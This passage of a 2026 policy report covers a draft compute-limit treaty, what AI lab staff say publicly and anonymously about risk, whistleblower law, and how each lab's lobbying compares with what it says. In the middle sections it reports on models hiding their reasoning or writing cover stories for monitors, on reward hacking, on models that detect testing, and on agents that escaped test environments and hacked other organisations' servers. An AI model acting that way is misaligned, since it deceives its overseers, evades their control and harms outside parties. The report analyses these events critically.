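| 10^26 operations | New York's RAISE Act applies |

The draft would therefore ban a new training run that used only a tenth of the computing power that triggers Europe's strictest duties. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing power as the draft would allow. People could keep using existing models.

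Inspectors would then have to find the chips. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised, expensive processors, and few companies can make them. Intelligence agencies and police would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

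Some arithmetic shows why the draft sets the figure so low. If each H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them perform 1.6 × 10^16 and would need about two years to reach the banned level of 10^24 operations, but only a week to reach 10^22. A secret group with 16 chips could easily break the monitoring rule but would struggle to train a large model. A group with 1,600 hidden chips could reach the banned level in about a week, so the scheme depends on inspectors finding clusters of that size.

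They must also check what the known chips are being used for. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to data centres, and tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some visits. The basic task is to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. This distinction is less helpful once AI does AI research, because a model that designs experiments or invents training methods counts as running. A lab could obey the limit on training and still make rapid progress on research ideas.

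Scher and colleagues deal with this by restricting the research itself. They have to, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would fit under the 10^24 limit in a little over three years. The draft cites governments' existing restrictions on some nuclear and chemical weapons research as experience to build on. But AI research needs no rare materials, and thousands of people around the world know how to do it. Restricting research looks like the weakest part of the plan, and it is also the part most directly relevant to recursive self-improvement.

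An agreement would also have to include countries other than its founders. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if the United States and China both paused, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect other countries to join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions. This is at least one way the rest of the world might follow the United States and China, as Dean Ball of OpenAI hoped it would.

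The draft acknowledges serious drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead, leaks of secrets through inspections and some added risk of authoritarian abuse. It also says the political will does not yet exist. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is small could reasonably reject the bargain even if every inspection worked.

Europe and Britain would not sit on the draft's executive council at first, but states with particular leverage over AI development could join later. Europe has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Withholding those machines would affect the labs' future computing power much more directly than a fine under the AI Act, but the effects would take years to appear and would reach every buyer of advanced chips.

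## What do staff say anonymously or on leaving, and how reliable is it?

Lab employees who talk to journalists anonymously or speak out after resigning have described a more alarming situation than the signed statements do. In November 2026, some said their companies' newest models were too dangerous to release, and some thought training should stop altogether. These accounts are good evidence of serious disagreement inside the labs, but they don't show how many employees share these fears.

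### Unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026), published by Axios on November 24, reported that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. According to the story, these models were far more capable than the public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

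The story relied on "more than two dozen sources" who knew about the internal debates, some of them outside the companies, and it gave no figure for "many". OpenAI and Anthropic together had roughly 16,000 staff, according to the LinkedIn headcounts from July. Even if every source had been a current employee, they would have made up only about one in 600 staff. Each source could describe colleagues' opinions as well as their own, but several may have been describing the same colleagues.

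Part of the problem, according to the story, is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for passing tests. A model can sometimes earn a reward by cheating, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat, including ways round their safety guardrails. The other part is monitoring. Researchers have relied on models writing out their reasoning before they act, so that a monitor can catch a plan to break the rules. Mills' sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the monitors. If that is right, reasoning that looks harmless is no longer good evidence that a model will behave safely.

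Some of the insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. The insiders also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would make it harder for outsiders to misuse the models, but it wouldn't slow automated AI research.

Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment. It also mentioned delays to pretraining. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In the replies quoted, neither company denied that staff were worried.

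Six days later, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei confirmed the training delay and said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. So Anthropic was holding models back, but Amodei gave a different reason from the one in Mills' story. Misuse filters stop people from getting dangerous help from a model. Amodei did not confirm the unnamed staff's fear that nobody could control the model itself.

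### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his reasons for thinking neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were locked in a race because they believed no rival would be as responsible as they were.

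The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon worked on pretraining, so his job was to make models more capable. His resignation is some evidence that people outside safety teams share the worry, though he is only one person.

Leaving also cost him money. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He therefore had no financial reason to exaggerate how powerful Anthropic's technology was. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic.

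However, Coxon had only four months to get to know Anthropic, and he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He expected that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. His charge of irresponsibility is mainly an objection to the race itself, and he did not report any specific wrongdoing. According to The Next Web, he also argued that private companies shouldn't decide by themselves to develop such powerful AI, which supports some kind of outside control but not by any particular country.

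Two Anthropic employees who stayed in their jobs supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". In the same post, he put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade and said Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, said in a personal capacity that researchers still had no reliable way to align AI systems.

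Hubinger's admission that there was no plan is more informative than his estimate of 10 per cent. He is well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan, and he said this while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nobody can check the probability, and The Next Web notes that many serious researchers put it far lower. Nolan cites a 2022 AI Impacts survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. The survey set no deadline, so Hubinger's estimate for a single decade was considerably more pessimistic.

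Insiders disagree about how worried their bosses are. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon similarly said that many executives and senior researchers use moderate language in the press but "express fear privately". But several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared executives would put profits before safety. These accounts could all be accurate if Marks was thinking mainly of senior researchers, or if some executives are frightened but carry on regardless.

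### Other departures

On September 14, less than a week after Coxon's post, Bilal Chughtai wrote that AI had "the potential to kill us all" and that time to prevent it might be running out. He had worked on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind until July, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) reported that Josh Engels, who had recently left DeepMind's AGI safety team, had warned of "immense harm" within five years. Kanchwala writes in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that both had raised concerns about the pace of AI development.

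Chughtai posted his warning about two months after leaving. The warnings may therefore have clustered in September because people felt able to speak then, or expected an audience, rather than because they had just become worried.

Other people left Google for different reasons. Alex Turner, who had signed the call for AI red lines while at DeepMind, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he left because of Google's work for federal agencies and the military. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), DeepMind staff complain of delays and exhaustion, which is nearly the opposite of complaining that AI is advancing too fast. Some of Google's best-known researchers went to competitors. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind modern language models, left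 for OpenAI in June, and that the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. People who move from one frontier lab to another are presumably willing to keep building frontier AI.

Staff can also leave for mixed reasons. In February, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described safety researchers publicly quitting leading labs. One of them was Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, whose farewell letter was about a "whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. He was also proud of his work there. That same week OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, which was meant to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Management made that decision, so it doesn't show what the team's members thought about the pace of AI.

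Devin Kim, the best-known dissenter from xAI, says the company fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns about its chatbot, Grok. He had joined in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position. He sued in June 2026, and Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his claim that the dismissal came just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. In the suit, he says that Musk expected proper safety testing but that the co-founder Jimmy Ba, who supervised Kim, rejected it. Kim is seeking damages, and xAI did not immediately respond to his allegations.

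*xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that a former xAI engineer, apparently Kim, testified about Grok's risks at a New York City Council hearing in October. Kim complained that xAI neglected safety, which is not quite the same as saying that AI is advancing too fast. Many other people left xAI in February (Axios, 2026), but high turnover is not evidence of dissent.

No one is known to have resigned from Meta in 2026 in protest at the pace of AI. In late June Meta hired specialists from the safety start-up Virtue AI, including its co-founder Dawn Song, who signed the July statement. About three months later it let the Virtue AI recruits go, according to 전 (2026), in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*. Meta's spokesperson blamed clashing work styles and said the company's safety research would continue. He told Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, that the arrangement "didn't work out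 as planned". We don't have the specialists' account, so we can't tell whether they and Meta disagreed about safety.

### Why staff stay quiet

OpenAI has dropped the exit agreement under which former employees could lose their shares for criticizing the company, but employees at every AI company still have to keep technical secrets. Someone who leaves can safely say they are frightened, but may not be able to describe the test result that frightened them. This may be why resignation posts tend to contain strong language and few details.

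Shares can delay criticism as well as prevent it. Axios notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked for years and presumably left with vested stock. Employees with the same worries may still be waiting for their shares to vest. Anthropic's stock market listing should weaken one kind of pressure, because shareholders in a public company can eventually sell without its permission, but it does not help staff whose shares have not vested.

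Speaking out can also damage a career, but it doesn't always. Kim, for example, became president of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement. People who want to stay in a lab have more to fear. According to Perrigo's account of the 2024 Gladstone study, staff expected to lose their influence if they went public.

Employees can raise concerns inside the company first, but they may doubt that this will achieve anything. In 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit founded in Berlin, found that five of the six AI companies in its target group did not publish their whistleblowing policies. It rated only how open the companies were, so an unpublished policy could still be good, but outsiders cannot check.

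Over several months, Turner asked many people, including senior people known for their concern about AI ethics, to act against military work, and nearly all declined. Turner wrote in Transformer that Google's classified deal made "zero binding concessions" to the employees who objected. The dispute was about military work, but colleagues worried about the pace of AI could also have concluded from it that objecting internally achieves little.

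A study of six named whistleblowers at technology companies is more encouraging. AIWI reports that every case led to some change at the company. Two directly influenced new laws. AIWI also reports that the whistleblowers tried internal channels before going outside, although its case studies say that only a majority began internally. One of the six, Shane Jones, raised concerns about Microsoft's image generator in 2024 and still works there, but another lost her job at Google. The results are probably too positive, because people whose complaints had no effect are less likely to become well-known cases.

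### Legal protection

California's SB 53 partly closes the gap in whistleblower law that the "Right to Warn" signers complained about in 2024. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and it requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Illinois has also passed whistleblower protections, but New York's RAISE Act does not include any.

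SB 53's protections have two big limits for an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast. They cover only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. They also apply to reports of particular dangers and breaches of the law, not to a general belief that a lab should slow down. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. That worry is reasonable for disclosures to the press but much weaker for confidential reports to a public official.

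In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an encrypted online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if the person wishes. EU rules against retaliation have covered people who report such breaches since August 2, 2026. The tool lets staff at American labs reach a regulator outside the United States without taking a public position. But EU law would do little for an engineer fired in California, and DeepMind's London staff can't count on it either, because Britain is outside the EU. Anonymity probably protects most lab employees better than the EU's rules do.

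### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey

AIWI has also set up an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI. The core part takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. Respondents can also book an interview. AIWI asks respondents whether they know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels staff can use. The ethics board of Coventry University, AIWI's partner in the project, approved the questions.

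The survey's listed topics do not include the pace of AI or regulation, so it could help explain why worried staff stay silent but probably won't show how many want AI to slow down. AIWI also says it will not compare or rank companies, and respondents do not have to name their employer.

Checking respondents' identities is difficult because AIWI promises not to collect them in its survey. It relies partly on "verified entry points", meaning recruitment methods that give a first indication of who people are and where they work, but it doesn't say publicly what those methods are. It also asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, looks for odd patterns in how people complete the survey, and removes contradictory responses. These checks would probably catch careless impostors, but not former employees who remember enough to answer the questions.

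AIWI's privacy promise is also slightly inconsistent, since it advertises "no metadata collection" but says elsewhere that it monitors metadata on survey completion. It may mean only that it collects nothing identifying, but the inconsistency could easily deter a nervous employee from taking part. AIWI has promised a report, but there are no known results as of early December 2026.

### Comparing the kinds of evidence

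Suppose that 200 of a lab's 1,000 employees, or 20 per cent, want a slowdown. If 5 per cent of them talk to a reporter, but only 1 per cent of the other 800 do, the reporter hears from 10 people who want a slowdown and 8 who don't, which suggests 56 per cent support. If a quarter of the 200 are willing to sign a letter, it gets 50 names, which suggests only 5 per cent support. The selection effect can therefore make concern look much more or less common than it is.

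| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What can exaggerate concern | What can hide concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reports | Disputes and test results that nobody will discuss on the record | Worried staff have more reason to call a reporter, and several may repeat one rumour | Fear that the company will trace a leak |
| Resignations | That someone cared enough to give up a job | Contented people rarely announce why they left | Worried staff stay to keep their influence or shares, or leave without comment |
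| Signed letters | The minimum number who support a particular text | Vague wording, or a boss who has signed | Some who agree won't sign, and others find the text too weak |
| Surveys | How common a view is among those who answer | People with strong worries are keener to respond | Staff who doubt the promise of anonymity don't respond |

Agreement between these sources is weaker evidence if they are not independent. For example, Coxon told Axios in September that it was "just a daily fact" of the work that models know when researchers are testing them, and in November Mills' sources described models that misled their monitors. But a former employee can be a named critic in one story and an unnamed source in another, so two such accounts may come from the same person.

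An independent body could avoid most of these distortions by surveying people chosen at random from complete staff lists, provided most of them answered. Only the companies have such lists, and none is known to have offered them to outside researchers for this purpose.

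## How do staff views compare with each company's position?

Anthropic's chief executive and the staff who speak publicly mostly ask for the same things. OpenAI researchers have donated to a politician, while a group funded by the company's president worked to defeat that politician. Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement on the same day Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival labs' talk of "doom". Google and xAI are harder to judge because one famous man at each company makes most of the public statements.

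| Company | July signers | Company endorsed the statement? | What its best-known leader says | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 330 | Yes | Altman wants shared limits on capability | Signed |
| Anthropic | 533 | Yes | Amodei wants a law that slows development | Signed |
| Google | 191 | No known endorsement | Hassabis wants a US-led standards body | Signed, with complaints |
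| Meta | 62 | No known endorsement | Zuckerberg rejects talk of "doom" | Refused |
| xAI | 0 | No known endorsement | Musk warns of danger and praises rivals' plans | Signed the safety chapter only |

The companies made their choices about the Code in the summer of 2025, a year before the EU could fine any of them.

### OpenAI

OpenAI endorsed the July statement almost at once, but cautiously. Its endorsement, which thezvi reproduces, placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future". Some of its researchers were more concerned. Geoff Penington, who signed the statement, used to wish that "big training wins" were easier to find, but wrote that "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

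By September, the views of OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, sounded closer to Penington's than to those in the endorsement. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that internal results had given him "a strong expectation" that AI could keep up its current pace of progress into recursive self-improvement.

Pachocki worries most about how to check what models will do. Nobody has a good theory of how a model will behave in situations unlike its training, so OpenAI depends on watching what its models do and reading the reasoning they write out first. He reported that this reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide. Models now mix it with messages to people and to other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages in training, which may teach a model to tidy up its written reasoning as well. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can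 do more without writing anything down.

He concluded that labs should scale only as fast as their confidence in safety allows, and that voluntary safety policies should become "widely mandated safety bars". Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. He didn't say which he preferred, so the essay supports regulation by someone outside the labs without favoring the US government or anyone else.

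In the same essay, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier. The company has passed up extra work on its models' mathematical ability to concentrate on this and on automating alignment research. Yet he would like everybody to slow down, and he added that he was not recommending a great acceleration as the right choice for researchers collectively.

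Three days later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, gave a more reassuring account in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement was "not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it was safe. The two accounts are compatible if "fully" is read strictly, because OpenAI can automate most of its research and still say that people supervise the process. But neither man offered a test for when that supervision would have become a formality, and an employee who fears losing control would want one.

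### Altman and Brockman's capability limits

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on a limit to how far superintelligence can exceed human ability. They argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far enough beyond their understanding, according to VandeHei and Allen.

The ceiling could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing, which also worried Pachocki.

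To measure capability they suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage one word at a time and gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ. Its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If the passage has three words and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the average uncertainty per word was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower score, and a perfect one would score 1.

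Perplexity takes little compute to measure and, unlike an exam, doesn't run out of hard questions. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's scores on December 4 and offered to collaborate, but set out serious objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at research without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. The last objection is awkward for OpenAI because the unnamed staff who spoke to Axios in November blamed this kind of training for teaching models to cheat.

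Altman and Brockman also left out most of what would make the proposal binding. Constantin notes that they did not say what the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to a lab that didn't. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, but they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Without a number for the first limit, nobody can tell when the commitment to human control should override the commitment to keep building.

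OpenAI can cite one sacrifice, its decision in September to suspend work on its strongest models after one of its agents got out of a test environment. The company says this came "at a real competitive cost", Constantin reports.

### OpenAI's lobbying

In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that 15 of its employees publicly supported. Its lobbying has since moved much closer to those employees' position.

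The change is easiest to see in its treatment of state laws. Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois audit bill before the legislature passed it in May. OpenAI's support pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, one of the groups behind the July statement, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*.

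In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, after its own models broke into Hugging Face (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Lehane said one of the duties OpenAI had advocated there would require a company to notify the victim promptly in writing if its model got past another organisation's security and reached protected systems or confidential data. Had this been law in July, OpenAI would have had to send such a notice.

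Lehane also endorsed four more California bills in September, including one to designate qualified safety assessors and another to regulate AI auditors. He admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. But he listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported" without mentioning that the company had earlier opposed it.

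On September 15 Lehane backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would require independent audits of the largest developers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time OpenAI has supported a federal mandate of that kind.

Lehane calls the state campaign "reverse federalism", meaning that if enough states adopt similar safeguards, they create a national standard that Congress can later write into law. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, gives the less flattering explanation that OpenAI will work with whichever legislature lets it help write the rules. The record so far fits both explanations. If a large state passed a law much stricter than the ones OpenAI has endorsed, the company's response would help distinguish them. Lehane wrote that harmonising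 the states' rules "does not mean freezing requirements in place", so OpenAI would need to explain why it opposed such a law if it did.

None of this is a request for regulation from abroad. Lehane wants "compatible international standards", including standards for when development should slow or stop, but he thinks the United States can lead only if it first establishes credible rules at home. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* likens the federal rules he wants to the system that Brussels "has just agreed to thin out". The two are similar, though the EU did not change its requirements for frontier models.

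### Political money at OpenAI

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. The group favours rapid AI development and lighter regulation. It had $31.5 million at the end of June, far more than its opponents, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

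Brockman is among the biggest backers of Leading the Future. He and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $50 million to its network and to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that reviewed federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. Alex Bores, who had championed New York's RAISE Act, lost his June primary for Congress after an affiliate of Leading the Future spent $6 million against him.

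Some OpenAI employees gave money to the side opposing Brockman. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven of them gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded partly to counter the network Brockman supports. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, gave $200,000 to another committee that backed Bores. Mission Local also counted 16 OpenAI employees who gave Bores $86,000 directly, and 17 who gave $93,000 to Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and was running for Congress in San Francisco.

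Those gifts total about $594,000, a little over 1 per cent of what the Brockmans gave. Two or three people gave roughly two-thirds of the total, depending on whether Cerón Uribe was one of the two employees who gave a combined $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance.

Most of the donors also signed open letters. Leo Gao, Gabriel Wu and Jason Wolfe each gave $7,000 to Bores and $7,000 to Wiener, according to Transformer's list of donations. That is the most one person may give a candidate for a primary and a general election together. Gao, Wu and Cerón Uribe had signed the 2025 call for red lines, and Wolfe and Gao had signed the July statement. The filings therefore add little to the letters as evidence of how many people at OpenAI are worried. They do show that some signers will spend money in support of what they signed, even when their company's president is funding the opposing side.

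Brockman was the only OpenAI donor to Leading the Future on Transformer's list. Perhaps none of his colleagues agree with him, but any who do could reasonably have decided that his $12.5 million made their own donations unnecessary.

OpenAI says the dispute has nothing to do with the company. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 1, 2026), it said that it had given nothing to candidates or super PACs, that Brockman acted in a personal capacity and that it does not direct Leading the Future. But Lehane took part in the early conversations about founding the group, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo cites. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* adds that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane chose one of the group's two leaders, and that neither OpenAI nor the group denied this when asked.

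OpenAI's statement could still be accurate, because advising on how to set up a group isn't the same as directing it afterwards. But the man who runs OpenAI's campaign for state safety laws apparently helped to create an organisation that wants Congress to override those laws, so employees could reasonably wonder which effort he expected to succeed.

Altman's own recorded gifts are too small to be much evidence of his views. He gave $7,000 to the campaign of Senator Mark Warner, who has introduced an AI safety bill, and $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

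### Anthropic

Amodei now wants to slow AI development, but in his September essay he wrote that the idea "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying alignment with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, at Anthropic and elsewhere, from about the summer of 2026, and because of the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of more capable agents, no better aligned than OpenAI's had been, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By the end of November, he wanted a federal law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the labs, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement,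 and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole.

Anthropic employees who want binding rules can therefore quote their own chief executive. According to Mission Local, Amodei also gave $1 million to Public First, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules, and five of his employees gave it another $2.2 million in total. The donors were not all safety researchers, since one of the five, Nicholas Joseph, leads pretraining. Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher, gave $790,000 to a committee that backed Bores. Anthropic itself gave $20 million to Public First's parent organisation, according to Axios.

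Part of this agreement probably comes from hiring. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that candidates who want to seem like a good cultural fit have a reason to praise Anthropic's responsible practices whether or not they care about them. Researchers who find the company's warnings silly can also apply elsewhere.

The employees furthest from Amodei, who opposes a pause, are the ones who want to stop training altogether.

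### Anthropic's promises and its leaked bill

The larger discrepancy at Anthropic is between what Amodei publishes and what the company has promised or lobbied for. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In November it still delayed a training run, and Amodei wrote that the company would stop building AI if it no longer believed safe development was possible. The delay and the statement give employees and regulators much less to hold Anthropic to than the old commitments did, because the company chose when and how long to delay and would decide for itself whether it still held that belief.

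A confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress caused more embarrassment. Politico published it on October 16, and The Next Web described the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It also differs from what Amodei asked for six weeks later:

| | Leaked bill, October | Amodei's essay, November |
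|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | The government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | The government may block training or releases |
| State laws | Overrides some of them | States may go further "in most areas" |

After the leak, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The November essay may show that the company listened to its critics. Amodei's essays may also just be bolder than the drafts his lobbyists give congressional staff, because the drafts have to win votes. The revised bill will be better evidence of the company's position than either essay.

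Mowshowitz quotes with approval the passage of the essay in which Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by carelessness. The second point would deny Anthropic that protection, which is among the most valuable things a company can get from a federal law. The qualifiers "primarily" and "in most areas" leave room for a federal law to preempt some state laws.

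In a November 18 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, signers including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster, so they can't all have wanted the same remedy. Going by Pachocki's essay, the accusation would fit OpenAI equally well. Jacob Coxon said something similar when he resigned from Anthropic, so the accusation is harder to dismiss as a complaint from outsiders who don't know the company.

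Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting Amodei design the remedy. Karpf notes that Anthropic was then winning the race, was preparing to sell shares and had been boasting of a $30 trillion market. This objection, like the charge of regulatory capture, is weaker against the speed limit, because the limit would restrict the leading company first.

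### Google

Google's position on regulation is mostly that of Demis Hassabis. His competitors welcomed his plan for an industry-funded body that would begin with voluntary reviews. Altman called it "thoughtful" and Musk called it "a good starting point", according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. It probably helped that the plan would require less of them immediately than Amodei's would.

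On November 30 Hassabis also endorsed Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on human control of AI, and said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". He is the only one of the five companies' leaders known to have publicly backed the British initiative, which is a principle and a plan for negotiations and has no text that would oblige Google to do anything. Three weeks earlier Google had not signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which did have a text. Its promises were so weak that the burden of keeping them is unlikely to have been the reason. Google may not have wanted to get ahead of the American government, which didn't sign either.

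Google has also been guarded about European regulation. When it signed the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that the Code and the AI Act risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe. Employees who want regulation to slow AI down would presumably consider that a benefit.

At least two senior people at Google DeepMind, strategy chief Jasjeet Sekhon and safety and alignment lead Anca Dragan, signed the July statement within a day. According to thezvi, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, but thezvi mentions no endorsement by Google. DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda, who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024, also signed the July statement and was pleased to find "consensus across labs".

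Xerxes Dotiwalla, a signer who works on safety at DeepMind, wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but not "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". This would be a problem for Hassabis's plan, because a standards body that reviews models before release would mostly run the first kind of test. If Dotiwalla is right, a model could pass every review and still be unsafe, and the option to slow down would matter more than the reviews.

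Political donations are weak evidence of opinion at DeepMind. Mission Local found that DeepMind employees gave at least $320,000 to federal races, but $250,000 of that was a single gift to Public First from a software engineer, Kate Woolverton. Alex Turner, who has since resigned over military work, gave at least half of the $19,000 that four employees donated to Wiener. Turner told Mission Local that he donated partly because no US law requires labs to tell the federal government when their models break into computer systems.

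### Meta

Meta's leadership has been the most consistent of the five, with little difference between what the company says about regulation and what it lobbies for. It opposed SB 1047 and did not sign the Paris Call. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". That September it announced its own super PAC to support state politicians friendly to the AI industry. Zuckerberg signed the White House accord a year later, but the accord has no means of enforcement.

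Zuckerberg's position differs from that of some of the scientists he hired. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist, signed the July statement, as did Dawn Song, then a vice-president of AI research, and Summer Yue, who directed the company's work on alignment and risk.

Even so, Zhao and Zuckerberg may disagree less than their timing suggests. The signers asked for tools that governments might need later, and someone can want those while finding most talk of doom overblown. But the signatures do contradict the view that only Meta's rivals worry about a runaway acceleration.

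Mission Local lists Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose agents escaped from tests and hacked other organisations' servers in the summer of 2026. OpenAI responded to its agents' break-in by asking California for a tougher law, and Amodei cited the same break-in as a reason to slow the whole industry. Meta is not known to have made a comparable change of policy.

### xAI

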